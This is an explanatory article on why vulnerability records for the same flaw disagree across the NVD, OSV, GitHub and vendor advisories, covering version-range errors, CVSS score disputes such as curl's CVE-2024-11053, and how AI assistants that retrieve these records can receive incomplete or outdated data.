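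Merging advisory databases can hide disagreements before anyone counts them. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) combined GitHub's advisories with Snyk's and had to convert several ways of writing a version range into one. When both sources covered the same flaw, the paper gave priority to Snyk's report because it usually had more detail. That is a sensible way to build a dataset, but anyone who uses it sees only one range, even where the two sources may have given different ones.

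### Measuring the overlap of two ranges

A count of ranges that "differ" treats one missing release the same as a completely different list. The Jaccard index is more informative. It divides the number of versions that both records name by the number that at least one of them names:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

To compare the version ranges in two records, a program first has to turn each range into a list of real releases. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), a study of the library versions that language models choose when they write Python, describes how to do this for OSV records. The researchers took any versions that a record lists outright, then expanded its "introduced", "fixed" and "last_affected" limits using the package's full release history. Both the records and the release history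 were from February 2026. Both lists in a comparison need to be from the same date, because a range with no upper limit grows every time the project publishes a release.

CVE-2021-33815, a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, is a simple example. The NVD listed version 4.4, but releases 4.4.1 to 4.4.4 were also vulnerable, and the project fixed the flaw in 5.0. Within the 4.4 series, the NVD listed one of the five vulnerable versions, so J = 1/5 = 0.2.

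An overlap can also shrink without anyone editing a record. For example, the web page for GHSA-5f7q-jpqc-wp7h showed fixed versions, but the advisory's OSV-format file lacked the matching "fixed" events (issue 7295 in GitHub's public advisory repository). An OSV range with no end includes every later release, so a scanner that reads the file reports patched releases as vulnerable.

Suppose a flaw enters a package in 2.0, the maintainers fix it in 2.4, and the newest release is 2.9. The page lists four affected releases, 2.0 to 2.3. The file lists all ten from 2.0 to 2.9, so J = 4/10 = 0.4. After two more releases, the file lists twelve and J falls to 0.33. A user who updates to 2.4 still gets the alarm, and the file lists no version that would stop it.

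GitHub users had noticed similar gaps before. *Never Emitted* (2026), which examines how GitHub's machine-readable records credit the people who report flaws, cites an older issue, number 1580, titled "Missing information in json files compared to the advisory page". The discussion of that issue goes back to at least 2023. A person reading GitHub's website and a program reading GitHub's files may therefore find different information for the same advisory.

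A user reported the opposite error for CVE-2024-24267, saying that OSV's range missed the vulnerable version altogether. If so, the overlap between the two is 0, and a scanner relying on OSV would fail to flag the vulnerable software. Either record may have changed since these reports, but the errors illustrate a weakness of the Jaccard index. It is symmetrical, so a low value can mean that a record includes too many versions or too few.

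Precision and recall distinguish wrongly listed versions from missing ones, but calculating them requires knowing the correct set. In the FFmpeg example, the NVD's precision is 1 and its recall is 0.2, because the one version it lists is vulnerable but four others are missing, which leaves people using those four exposed. For the invented package, the file's recall is 1 but its precision is 0.4, so people waste time on the 60% of listed versions that are not vulnerable.

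### How the NVD's ranges compare with the code

Researchers usually work out the correct range from the project's change history. They start with the commit (a recorded change to the code) that fixed the flaw, identify the statements that made the old code vulnerable, and trace those statements back to the commit that introduced them. A release is affected if it contains the introducing commit but not the fix. For CVE-2021-20294 in Binutils, a set of programming tools, the introducing commit first appears in release 2.35 and the fix in 2.36, so the affected range runs from 2.35 up to, but not including, 2.36.

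*The (Un)Reliability of NVD Vulnerable Versions Data* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) applied this approach to versions 1 to 12 of the Chrome browser. The NVD had 539 entries for those versions by June 2012, but the researchers could verify only 167 (31%). They sorted the errors by whether the version listed in the NVD was older than all the vulnerable versions, newer than all of them, or listed for a flaw that existed only in unofficial releases such as betas.

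The largest recent check is in *Clovery*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues. Their tool, also called Clovery, follows a vulnerable function through a project's history, looking for pairs of related code lines from before and after the fix. They ran it on 1,502 CVEs in C and C++ projects, and four analysts then checked the results. The analysts ran working exploits against the software for 103 CVEs, used reports on project websites or blogs for 54, and read the code for the other 1,345.

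The NVD's version range was wrong for 1,072 CVEs, or 71.4%. The paper reports a lower error rate, 65.65%, because it counts only the 986 CVEs for which Clovery found the correct range and the NVD did not. It leaves out another 86 for which both were wrong.

A range counts as wrong if it has even one version too many or too few, but most of the ranges were still useful. Averaged over the CVEs, the NVD's precision was 0.82 and its recall was 0.86. On the 103 CVEs with working exploits, precision was 0.86 and recall was 0.87, so the result doesn't depend much on the analysts' reading of the code.

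Clovery's own scores depend more on how analysts checked the versions. Its precision was 0.98 where they read the code, 0.88 where they ran exploits and 0.73 where they relied on published reports. Part of the difference arises because the team counted some releases as safe when the exploit didn't work on them, even though they contained the vulnerable code.

Cheng, Shar and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Enhanced Static Analysis for Precise Identification of Vulnerable OSS Versions*, found that the NVD left out affected versions more often than it listed unaffected ones. Their tool, VERCATION, uses a language model to pick out the code statements that cause a flaw. They ran it on 342 CVEs and concluded that the NVD's list was incomplete for 134 (39%) and included unaffected versions for 56 (16%). Of the 134 incomplete lists, 108 named only one version. Four more CVEs had no version information.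 The researchers don't describe checking these 342 results by hand, so some of the apparent NVD errors may be VERCATION's.

They did check a smaller set thoroughly, testing 74 flaws in 11 projects with public exploits and examining the code of any release on which the exploit failed. The NVD's average precision across the projects was 0.70 and its average recall was 0.42. The pooled counts look much worse, as the NVD correctly listed 224 vulnerable versions, wrongly listed 333 safe ones and missed 1,398 vulnerable ones, an overlap of 0.11. Pooling gives more weight to projects with many releases, such as FFmpeg with 382, so the averages are a better guide to a typical project. The journal version, *VERCATION* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), extended the test to 122 flaws and reported 202 incorrect versions in the NVD.

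Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, studied more recent entries, the newest tenth of the patch-linked records in an April 2025 copy of the NVD. After exclusions, they had 557 flaws from 205 open-source C and C++ projects. Three of the researchers independently worked out when each flaw entered the code, then resolved their disagreements. In 85% of the records they compared, the NVD's range of affected versions began too early. The largest error was 9,765 days, almost 27 years.

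The 85% figure comes only from flaws for which the team's tool, D-SZZ, found the same introducing commit as the human annotators. These were about 73% of the 557, or roughly 400 flaws, and they may have simpler histories than the rest. The figure also concerns only the start of the affected range, so a record that begins too early could still miss the newest vulnerable release.

| Study | CVEs compared | What the researchers compared | Result for the NVD |
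|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1,502 | The whole range | 71% wrong, including 38% that start too early and 24% that end too early |
| Cheng and colleagues | 342 | The whole range, as judged by a tool | 39% incomplete, 16% too wide |
| Qi and colleagues | About 400 | The start of the range | 85% start too early |

*(The 38% and 24% for Kim and colleagues leave out the 86 CVEs that Clovery also got wrong.)*

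The studies differ on the usual direction of error, probably largely because they examined different entries. Many of the entries Cheng and colleagues describe date from 2017 to 2021 and name only the release in which somebody found the flaw. Qi and colleagues used new entries, for which the public information often gives a fixed version but no first affected version. They suggest that NVD analysts then mark all earlier versions as vulnerable. The 85% therefore does not mean that the NVD always errs by listing too many versions as vulnerable.

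All three sets consist of C and C++ flaws with a public patch, so they don't measure how accurate GitHub's reviewed advisories are for npm or Python packages, where the ranges use the package manager's own version numbers. The sets are also limited to entries that NIST had analysed. For the many newer CVEs it hasn't analysed, readers have to rely on the CNA's range, if the CNA gave one.

Reporting an error doesn't always get it corrected. Qi and colleagues reported 16 wrong ranges to the NVD, which updated all of them. Kim and colleagues requested changes for 20 CVEs that they had reproduced with exploits, and by October 2025 only four had changed. Qi and colleagues said they didn't report every discrepancy they found because the NVD requires detailed evidence on a public website, either a working exploit or a thorough analysis of the code.

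### Can a tool work out the correct range?

Disagreements between databases matter more because software can't reliably find the affected versions, which makes the records hard to check. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification*, tested 12 tools for this task on 1,128 flaws in nine C and C++ projects. No tool identified the exact set of affected versions for more than 45% of the flaws. Combinations of tools did better but stayed below 60%.

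The most accurate, VCCFinder, identified the affected versions exactly for 44.9% of the flaws. It included every vulnerable version for 68.8%, so for nearly a third of the flaws it would have marked at least one vulnerable release as safe. It scores better when individual versions are counted, with a precision of 79% and a recall of 77%. The overlap between its answers and the correct ones, calculated from the underlying counts, is 0.64.

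Many of the tools trace the lines that a fix deleted. They have no deleted line to trace when a fix only adds a missing check, as 329 of the 1,542 patches in the test did. The tools also make errors on projects that maintain several branches. One such project, the Linux kernel, supplied 717 of the 1,128 flaws in the test, so the tools might do better on simpler software.

Researchers report much higher scores for their own tools. Clovery's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 97%, and VERCATION's was 92%. Neither was among the 12 tools, but Kim and colleagues also tested one that was, SEM-SZZ. It scored 84% on their data and 73% on Chen and colleagues' data, so a tool's score on one set of flaws doesn't guarantee a similar score on another.

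The task is hard for people too. The two annotators who prepared the correct answers for the 12-tool test each had eight years' experience with C and C++ and spent about half an hour on each flaw. They initially disagreed on 134 of the 1,128 flaws (11.9%), and a third annotator helped resolve the differences. Some of the disagreement between databases is therefore what we would expect from competent people working separately.

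### How one flaw gets several fixed versions

Many projects maintain more than one branch, and each branch needs its own fixed version. If a project fixes a flaw in 2.8.5 on the old branch and in 3.2.1 on the new one, a complete record needs two ranges, one ending at each fixed version. If the record lists only "everything before 3.2.1", people who installed 2.8.5 get a false alarm, and if it lists only "everything before 2.8.5", people with 3.0 or 3.1 get no warning.

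Cheng and colleagues found projects that promptly fixed their newest branch but overlooked the fix when preparing releases on older ones. Someone on an older branch could then install its latest release, published after the fix, and still have the flaw. A release with a backported fix can also look vulnerable when it isn't, because it can keep much of its old version number, as Mandl and Mandl note.

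A fix can also exist in a project's code before it appears in a release. CVE-2018-19210 is a flaw in LibTIFF, a library for reading and writing image files. The public record listed 4.0.9 as vulnerable and 4.0.10 as fixed. Kim and colleagues found that the code of 4.0.10 didn't contain the fix, and they triggered the flaw in that release with a known exploit. The developers had written a fix but released it only in a later version. Anyone who relied on the record and updated to 4.0.10 would have remained vulnerable.

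Sometimes there is no fixed version to record yet. Cheng and colleagues found four cases, among the popular projects whose timelines they examined, in which the CVE appeared before the developers had committed a fix. Such a record can list only the versions known to be vulnerable at the time. If nobody updates it, later vulnerable releases stay off the list, as FFmpeg 4.4.1 to 4.4.4 did. An OSV record ending in "last_affected" can become outdated in the same way.

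A first fix may also be incomplete. Apache released Log4j 2.15.0 to fix Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), then found that some non-default configurations were still vulnerable. The remaining flaw received its own number, CVE-2021-45046, and Apache fixed it in 2.16.0. A record that lists 2.15.0 as the fixed version for CVE-2021-44228 is defensible because that CVE covers only the original flaw, but an adviser who wants the user to be safe would recommend a later release. Two sources can give different versions if one lists the release that fixed a particular CVE and the other recommends a release to install.

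### Which errors leave a user exposed?

Kim and colleagues sorted the 986 wrong ranges by the type of error. A range can have more than one.

| Error in the NVD's range | CVEs | What happens to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starts too early | 578 | False alarm on old releases that never had the flaw |
| Starts too late | 325 | No warning on old releases that have it |
| Ends too late | 194 | False alarm on releases that already have the fix |
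| Ends too early | 357 | No warning on newer releases that still have the flaw |
| Wrong in the middle | 184 | Mostly a false alarm on releases with a backported fix |

Because of the overlaps, the table gives only upper and lower limits on the share of ranges that leave somebody exposed. Of these 986 ranges, between 357 (36%) and 682 (69%) start too late or end too early. Between 59% and 78% start too early or end too late.

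A range that ends too early is probably the worst of these for careful users. They normally respond to a warning by moving to a newer release, and the record wrongly implies that the next one is safe, as happened with LibTIFF 4.0.10. A range that starts too late affects people who haven't updated for years. They may have other unfixed flaws, but they have no reason to suspect this one. *What happens when vulnerability scores fall apart?*, a Help Net Security article on research by Sonatype, reports that some maintainers leave old versions out of their ranges because they no longer support them, even though many organisations still use those versions.

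Chen and colleagues treat extra versions mainly as added maintenance work, which is reasonable for a single flaw. That work grows with the number of flaws and machines. Sonatype, which also has a commercial interest here, attributes tens of thousands of false alerts to version-range errors, according to Expert Insights. Staff who spend their days dismissing false alerts have less time for real ones and may start to dismiss those too.

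An advisory that names the wrong package can cause both false alarms and missed vulnerabilities. For a time, GitHub's advisory for CVE-2021-22118 named spring-core, although the flaw was in spring-web. A scanner that relied on the advisory then could flag spring-core and miss spring-web. Comparing version numbers would not have exposed the mistake, because both packages belong to the same framework, and packages in a framework usually share version numbers.

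## Why do the records differ, and which one is right?

Records of the same flaw differ because analysts judge it differently, details get lost when a record is converted from one format to another, and databases update at different times without anyone reconciling them. Only some of these conflicts have a right answer. If two records disagree about whether a release contains the flaw, one of them is wrong, but two different severity scores can both be defensible because each depends on assumptions about how people use the software.

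No publisher is the most reliable for every field. Software projects are usually the best source on their own releases, and Linux distributors on their own packages. But both make mistakes and don't always correct every copy of their data.

### Eight reasons for different scores

Zhang and colleagues showed conflicting scores to the NVD and six CNAs and asked why they differed. They sorted the answers into eight root causes, then discussed these with seven more experts from the FIRST group that maintains CVSS.

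| Root cause | How it leads to different scores |
|---|---|
| Legitimate difference | A distributor scores the flaw in its own product, which may have safer default settings than the original software |
| Different weakness category or product | Two flaws share a description but differ in kind, and the NVD uses only part of the full list of categories |
| Partial explanations | A CNA explains unusual choices, such as high attack complexity, but not ordinary ones |
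| Human error | A CNA submits wrong or incomplete data, and the NVD scores the flaw from that |
| Thin descriptions | The text leaves out something the score depends on, such as the privileges an attacker needs |
| Unequal information | The CNA has internal details or a working exploit that the NVD's analysts can't see |
| Different risk models | A flaw allows several attacks, and analysts score different ones |
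| Unclear standard | The CVSS definitions allow more than one reading |

Thin descriptions and unequal information each apply to five of the paper's 12 example CVEs, and no other cause applies to more than two. The researchers picked the examples, so these numbers don't show how common each cause is. Mistakes may also be under-reported, because the CNAs had little encouragement to admit them. The email inviting them to take part included the line "there is no right or wrong but just different reasons".

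Missing information matters so much partly because the NVD's analysts may assume the worst case when a detail is absent. Suppose a description doesn't mention that an attacker needs an administrator's account. The NVD's analyst chooses None for Privileges Required, while the vendor, who knows about the account, chooses High. The vendor's choice is accurate, though the NVD's is a sensible precaution. Mentioning the account in the description could have prevented the conflict.

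CVE-2024-20509 shows how different risk models can lead to different scores. An attacker can exploit it through a race condition, which is difficult, or disrupt the service by an easier route. A scorer can rate only the most damaging attack, or rate everything in the description together. The second method can combine the low complexity of the easy attack with the greater damage of the hard one, producing a high score for an attack that nobody can carry out.

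FIRST has tried to make the standard clearer. CVSS 4.0 splits the old Attack Complexity metric into Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements. FIRST's group also spent several meetings clarifying the User Interaction metric, which had caused arguments over cases such as cross-site scripting, where a victim's browser runs the attacker's code.

### The runC flaw: four organisations and two analysts

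runC is a program that starts containers, which are isolated environments for running software. CVE-2019-5736 lets an attacker inside a container overwrite the host machine's copy of runC and take over the machine. Zhang and colleagues compared four organisations' vectors with one from two analysts who had built a working attack on Ubuntu 22.04.

| Source | Attack Complexity | Privileges Required | Exploitability | Score |
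|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUSE | High | Low | 0.839 | 7.5 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 1.048 | 7.7 |
| NVD and Canonical | Low | None | 1.835 | 8.6 |
| The two analysts | Low | High | 1.079 | 7.7 |

*(All five vectors have Attack Vector Local, User Interaction Required, Scope Changed, and High for Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability.)*

Scope is Changed because the damage spreads from the container to the host. That calls for a different formula from the one for Scope Unchanged. The three impact metrics never vary, so the impact is the same throughout:

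- Combined impact = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.9148
- Impact = 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.048
- Score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), with a ceiling of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

For the NVD and Canonical, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835. The score is 1.08 × 7.883 = 8.51, which rounds up to 8.6.

Every score is in the High band, so someone who looks only at the label sees no conflict. Comparing the scores also misses some of the disagreement, because Red Hat and the analysts both arrive at 7.7 despite disagreeing about two metrics.

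The analysts' value for Privileges Required matches none of the four organisations'. They chose High because the attack needs root access (full administrative control) inside the container. SUSE chose Low, and the other three chose None. An attacker who supplies a malicious container image can have root inside it without an account on the host, which may be why those three chose None. If so, they could agree with the analysts about how the attack works but disagree about which privileges count.

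The disagreement over Attack Complexity has two possible explanations. SUSE and Red Hat use the same description of the flaw and both chose High, while the NVD and Canonical share a different description and chose Low. Each pair may have chosen its value because of the description's wording. Alternatively, the attack may be easier on Ubuntu than on the other distributions, in which case both values are right. Canonical maintains Ubuntu, and the analysts, who also chose Low, built their attack on it. One flaw isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

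The analysts' experience didn't always lead them to a different vector. For Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847), a Linux kernel flaw, they chose the same one as the NVD, SUSE and CISA, even though they thought the description lacked detail on Attack Complexity and User Interaction.

### The dispute over curl's password leak

curl is a tool and library for transferring data over the internet. It can read passwords from a file named `.netrc`. On 11 December 2024 its maintainers disclosed CVE-2024-11053, a flaw that could send one site's password to another site when the first redirected curl to the second. According to Stenberg's *netrc and redirect credential leak* (2024), the leak happened only if the user had turned on both features and the file had an entry for the second site with no password in it. The maintainers rated the flaw Low.

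The curl maintainers didn't give a CVSS vector for CVE-2024-11053 because the project doesn't use CVSS. CISA supplied one the same day, with a score of 9.1 (Critical), and security websites soon reported a critical flaw in curl. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, describes what followed in *The CVE-2024-11053 Sunday shenanigans* (2024). At 15:42 on Sunday 15 December, he submitted a correction to CISA's public data, proposing a score of 5.3. At 18:13 CISA published a different correction, which lowered the score to 3.4.

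CISA changed five of the eight metrics. Its old and new vectors both still appear in CIRCL's *ghsa-h288-5fq8-5pfw* (2024), a page from Luxembourg's incident response centre that reproduces GitHub's advisory and the CVE record. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-11053* gives a third.

| Metric | CISA, first score | CISA, revised score | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Complexity | Low | High | High |
| User Interaction | None | Required | None |
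| Scope | Unchanged | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | Low | High |
| Integrity | High | None | None |
| Score and band | 9.1, Critical | 3.4, Low | 5.9, Medium |

*(All three vectors have Attack Vector Network, Privileges Required None and Availability None.)*

Stenberg (2025) argues in *CVSS is dead to us* that CISA's analysts score too many products to understand each one, and that CVSS works only when the scorer knows how people use the software. curl has more than twenty billion installations. The base score also cannot account for a flaw affecting very few users. The curl team considered publishing made-up scores to stop CISA from adding its own, but decided this would be close to lying.

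According to Stenberg, CISA didn't explain either score, but someone replying to him on Mastodon defended the choice of low attack complexity. They argued that some legitimate configurations make curl reveal the password, and that wherever one exists, the other site can easily get it. The dispute is over whether a rare configuration counts as an obstacle to the attack or as part of the situation in which the attack takes place.

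That is a reasonable defence of one metric, but it doesn't fully explain the 9.1 score. CISA also rated Integrity High, although the flaw reveals a password and doesn't itself alter anything. With Integrity at None and the rest of CISA's first vector unchanged, the score would be 7.5. The analyst probably reached Critical by counting what an attacker might do later with the stolen password.

CISA's decision to publish a score at all is easier to defend. CVE records don't have to include one, but Stenberg acknowledges that many users want one, and the curl team had declined to provide it. heise online's *Vulnerability assessment* reports that some readers thought the attack on CVSS went too far. They pointed out that the base score is only a starting point. CVSS has further metrics for changes over time and for the user's own environment, but few people use them.

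The maintainers' rating was more accurate than CISA's first score, which CISA later revised to Low. Red Hat's Medium rating is also reasonable. Red Hat also judged the attack difficult, but it treated the loss of a password as serious.

The same disagreement returned in 2026. curl's *password leak with netrc and user in URL* (2026) describes CVE-2026-8926, another way for curl to use the wrong password from `.netrc`. The fix for the 2024 flaw had introduced it. The maintainers again rated the flaw Low. Stenberg's protest had led to a correction of the 2024 score, but CISA again chose 9.1, using the same vector as in its first attempt in 2024. OSV's *CVE-2026-8926* (2026) still had that score after an update on 28 October, and the source ID in WatchStack's *CVE-2026-8926* (2026) identifies it as CISA's. Red Hat's bug tracker, in *Information disclosure via incorrect .netrc password lookup*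 (2026), rates the flaw medium.

### What gets lost between formats

The curl team's Low rating doesn't fit easily into the databases that copy it. OSV.dev has two entries for the 2026 flaw. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8926* (2026), which comes from curl's own data, lists "Low" in a section for information specific to the source database. The other, which OSV converts from the CVE record, has CISA's vector in the standard severity field. A program that looks for a CVSS vector in that field will find 9.1 and may never read the maintainers' rating.

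Conversion can also lose a project's older branches. curl's advisory lists 8.11.1 to 8.20.0 as affected but excludes patched releases on three branches, starting with 8.14.2, 8.16.1 and 8.20.1. An accurate record therefore needs three ranges:

- from 8.11.1 up to, but not including, 8.14.2
- from 8.15.0 up to, but not including, 8.16.1
- from 8.17.0 up to, but not including, 8.20.1

The NVD lists one affected range, from 8.11.1 up to 8.21.0, according to the copy of its data published by the security company Intruder. That range wrongly includes all three patched releases. The converted OSV entry has the same limits, but it also lists the affected releases individually and omits the patched ones. Two scanners could therefore give different results for curl 8.14.2 from the same OSV entry if one uses the range and the other uses the list.

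Inconsistent names cause a different kind of error. Mandl and Mandl point out that version 2.14.1 of the Log4j library may appear on a computer as a file named `log4j-core-2.14.1.jar`, which matches neither its Maven name nor its CPE name exactly. Projects also change their names or split into separately maintained versions. If a program links the file to the wrong product, it will apply a correct version range to the wrong software.

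The start of a range is often a guess, because finding the first vulnerable release may require searching through years of old code. Marking every version before the fix as affected is both cautious and quick. According to Help Net Security, Sonatype found that some maintainers publish broad ranges simply because that is easier than finding the exact limits.

### Corrections that don't reach every copy

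Even a careful search can initially misidentify the version where a flaw began. curl's original advisory for CVE-2024-11053 listed 6.5 as the first affected version. The maintainers later traced the flaw to a different code change, and the current version of the advisory, *netrc and redirect credential leak* (2024), lists 7.76.0 instead, which removes about 160 older releases from the affected range.

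The NVD's range reflects the correction and starts at 7.76.0 in CIRCL's *fkie_cve-2024-11053* (2024). CIRCL's copy of curl's own CVE record, which includes changes from November 2025, still lists every release back to 6.5 as affected. So the maintainers' advisory was right, but their CVE record was wrong, and the NVD, a third party, had a better range.

By contrast, CISA's revised severity score of 3.4 reached the CVE record and the NVD entry but not GitHub's unreviewed advisory. That advisory still had the 9.1 vector and the label Critical after an update on 3 November 2025, almost eleven months after CISA withdrew that score. The CVE record and the NVD entry also changed on 3 November, so a recent "modified" date doesn't mean someone has checked every field.

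In November 2025, the CVE record listed the right severity but the wrong versions, and GitHub's advisory listed a withdrawn severity. Mandl and Mandl explain that databases manage their updates independently, so new findings reach them at different times. Many of these differences are temporary, but some last because nobody has the job of comparing the records.

### When both records are right

Two records can list different fixed versions and both be correct if they describe different builds of the software. curl's advisory lists 8.14.1 as vulnerable to CVE-2026-8926 and recommends 8.21.0. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-8926* (2026), Ubuntu 25.10 has the fix in package version `8.14.1-2ubuntu1.4`. Here `8.14.1` is the upstream version, and the rest identifies Ubuntu's patched build. An Ubuntu user with this package doesn't need to install 8.21.0 to remove the flaw.

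Records can also differ and both be correct when one gives the version that fixed a flaw and the other gives the version it recommends. The NVD and OSV's *CURL-CVE-2024-11053* (2024) both give 8.11.1 as the fixed version for the 2024 flaw. curl's current advisory also states that 8.11.1 doesn't have that flaw, but recommends 8.12.0 or later because the original fix broke something else. Neither 8.11.1 nor 8.12.0 is a good choice today, because both have the 2026 flaw. Avoiding both flaws requires 8.21.0 or a patched release from an older branch.

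Severity can differ legitimately in the same way. By default, some Linux distributions turn on SELinux, which restricts what each program may do. A flaw that gives an attacker full control elsewhere may do much less damage there, so a distributor can reasonably give it a lower score than the upstream project does. The lower score is right only for that distributor's users who have left SELinux on.

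This explanation is also convenient for any vendor whose score differs. Red Hat's page on the 2024 curl flaw has a standard notice that scores depend on factors such as the version and how the vendor built the software. But Red Hat and CISA disagree on whether a user must take part, whether the damage crosses a security boundary and how serious the leak is. The page doesn't connect these disagreements to Red Hat's build, so they are more likely differences of judgement.

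In other conflicts, the records can't both be right. A user reported in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-7783 Inconsistencies* that one Red Hat data file listed the package `mozjs60` as unaffected by that flaw, while another, for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, listed it as affected. If both files refer to the same build, one of them is wrong. Choosing the vendor's record doesn't resolve this conflict, because both files come from Red Hat.

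### How far to trust the vendor

The vendor or project has the code, knows which branches it has patched and can often test an attack. The curl maintainers could state exactly which `.netrc` entries caused the leak, and they knew about the patched branches that the NVD's range left out. Distributors have the same advantage for their own packages, since they create the backports.

The data on scores don't show that vendors' incentive to make their flaws look minor has a large effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vendors tend to score flaws higher than the NVD when the two disagree. Their regression supports a weaker claim, that vendors' scores are higher relative to the NVD's than other CNAs' scores are. Particular vendors could still routinely understate severity without it showing in the average. Open-source projects can also have an incentive to understate severity. The severity rating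 curl gives a flaw determines how much it pays the reporter, so the maintainers save money by choosing a lower one. The reward for CVE-2024-11053 was $505, which is too little to have influenced the rating much.

Bug bounties may also push scores up. Zhang and colleagues speculate that people who report through bounty platforms emphasise the damage a flaw could do so that they qualify for a reward.

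Neglect is probably a bigger problem than deliberate understatement. A vendor that no longer supports an old release may leave it out of the affected range without testing it. According to Sonatype, researchers who publish a CVE often have little reason to improve its details later. In *VDB Woes* (2026), jericho, who has collected vulnerability reports since 1993, describes advisories as often incomplete and full of errors, from typos to entirely false reports. For CVE-2021-1471 and CVE-2022-20955, the NVD's description didn't match the original advisory, a mismatch that Zhang and colleagues attribute to mistakes in the data submitted to the CVE program.

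Some CNAs are researchers or commercial databases. The argument that the vendor knows its own product doesn't apply to their scores, even though those scores appear in the same part of the CVE record as a vendor's.

### How far to trust the NVD

The NVD's analysts have no product to protect, and they apply one set of rules to everyone's software, which makes their scores easier to compare across products than scores from hundreds of CNAs. They work from public information, so an outsider can check their reasoning. They can also correct a vendor's record when it leaves out old releases or exaggerates how difficult an attack is.

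NVD analysts are limited mainly by their reliance on public information, and they have too many CVEs to test each one. One CNA told Zhang and colleagues that readers should therefore rely on CNAs' scores, which is a reasonable argument, though the CNA has an interest in making it. Sonatype found that NVD scores in 2025 arrived six weeks after disclosure on average, and some took more than 50 weeks. Since NIST changed its policy in April 2026, many flaws have no independent NVD assessment.

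In Zhang and colleagues' groups of matching CVEs, Microsoft scored less consistently than the NVD, but Cisco scored more consistently. Cisco gave different vectors within 4 of 41 groups, compared with 9 for the NVD. CISA, which fills in scores that CNAs leave out, gave different vectors within 9 of 45 groups, compared with 3 for the NVD. These samples are small, and a scorer can be consistent but wrong. Still, the results give no reason to prefer every vendor to the NVD, or to treat CISA's scores as a substitute for the NVD's.

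### Which record to believe for each field

The best source for the **fixed version** is the advisory from whoever built the copy in use. For software downloaded from the project, that is the project's current advisory, and for a distributor's package, it is the distributor's advisory. The project's current advisory may differ from both the original announcement and the CVE record, as it did for curl.

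For the **affected range**, the project's current advisory is again the best place to start, particularly if the project patches several branches. The advisory is more reliable about the releases it lists as vulnerable than about the safety of those it leaves out, because the vendor may not have tested old releases. The NVD's ranges for C and C++ software are wrong too often to overrule a specific statement from the maintainers. But nobody seems to have checked vendors' ranges against the code on the same scale, so the preference for vendors is based mainly on their better access and on individual cases. A test or a careful reading of the code is stronger evidence than any of the records.

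A reviewed GitHub advisory usually gives the right **package name** for npm. It is much less reliable for Maven, where the code changed by the fix is better evidence of which package had the flaw.

No source deserves automatic preference on **severity**. Some metrics depend mostly on facts about the code, such as whether an attacker has to log in, and the vendor is more likely to know those. Others depend on what the software does for its users, and a distributor's score may suit its own customers better than anyone else's. When the facts are missing, the NVD's worst-case score is useful as an upper estimate. As with the runC flaw, even people who have carried out the attack may choose a value that no published record contains.

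## Which record reaches the assistant?

An assistant can weigh only the records that its software gives it. Four of five published vulnerability assistants and tools get their records of individual flaws only from the NVD or the CVE List, because their developers connected no other source. When an assistant searches a mixed collection or the web, the search ranking determines which records it receives, and the vendor advisory can be left out even when the collection contains it.

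Suppose someone asks, "Is curl 8.14.2 affected by CVE-2026-8926, and what fixes it?" That release already has the patch, but the NVD's range of affected versions wrongly includes it. An assistant that reads only the NVD entry will probably tell the user to replace a version that doesn't have the flaw.

### Looking up the CVE ID in one database

In the simplest method, the assistant passes the CVE ID from the question to a program that fetches the matching record, with no ranking involved. One such program, cyanheads' *nist-nvd-mcp-server*, queries only the NVD and uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools. It can fetch up to 100 CVEs by ID, search their descriptions for keywords, or find the CVEs that affect a given CPE name.

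For the curl question, this lookup would succeed but return the wrong range. The record includes reference links, but the assistant needs another tool to open them. Links to the fix itself are rare. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping NVD Records to Their Vulnerability-fixing Commits*, found that only 6.7% of NVD records link to a code repository and label that link as a patch.

Some lookups fetch only part of a record. A hundred full records can exceed a megabyte, which may not fit in the model's context window, so the server's documentation recommends a "brief" option for batches of more than ten. A brief record omits the affected versions, shortens the description and includes only one CVSS score, even when the NVD entry has conflicting scores from NIST and the CNA.

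A lookup can also fail because the question uses a different name for the flaw. Someone may ask about "Log4Shell" or GHSA-jfh8-c2jp-5v3q, but a tool that accepts only CVE IDs needs the matching CVE ID first. Following aliases also misses notices that distributors such as Ubuntu connect through the looser "upstream" link. If the lookup returns nothing, the model may answer from its training.

### Preparing a stored collection

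Other assistants search documents that their developers gathered in advance, which start to go out of date immediately. *ChatNVD* (Chopra, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that answers from NVD data downloaded on 18 September 2024. The curl maintainers disclosed CVE-2024-11053 that December, so a search of that data could not find it.

Existing records also change. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that of more than 200,000 vulnerabilities from the past decade, over 30,000 have had their records changed. A copy of the CVE data made on 13 December 2024 would give the curl flaw a score of 9.1, which CISA cut to 3.4 two days later.

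Before a collection can be searched, software splits each document into passages called chunks. The split can separate a version table from the heading that names the product and the flaw. A chunk that contains only "Affected: 8.11.1 to 8.20.0" matches neither "curl" nor the CVE ID, so a search may miss it. If the search does return it, the chunk doesn't show which flaw it describes or who published it.

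*Beyond Top-K* (2026) measured this kind of loss in a financial document. With 800-character chunks, 67.4% of the chunks containing figures had lost the unit of measurement. About 28% couldn't be matched to a year at any chunk size, because the document gave the year only once for a table many pages long. With 2,000-character chunks, copying the governing header rows into each chunk reduced the share without a unit from 18% to 0.3% but didn't solve the problem with years. Most security advisories are much shorter, but chunks of a long vendor bulletin covering many products could lose their headings in the same way.

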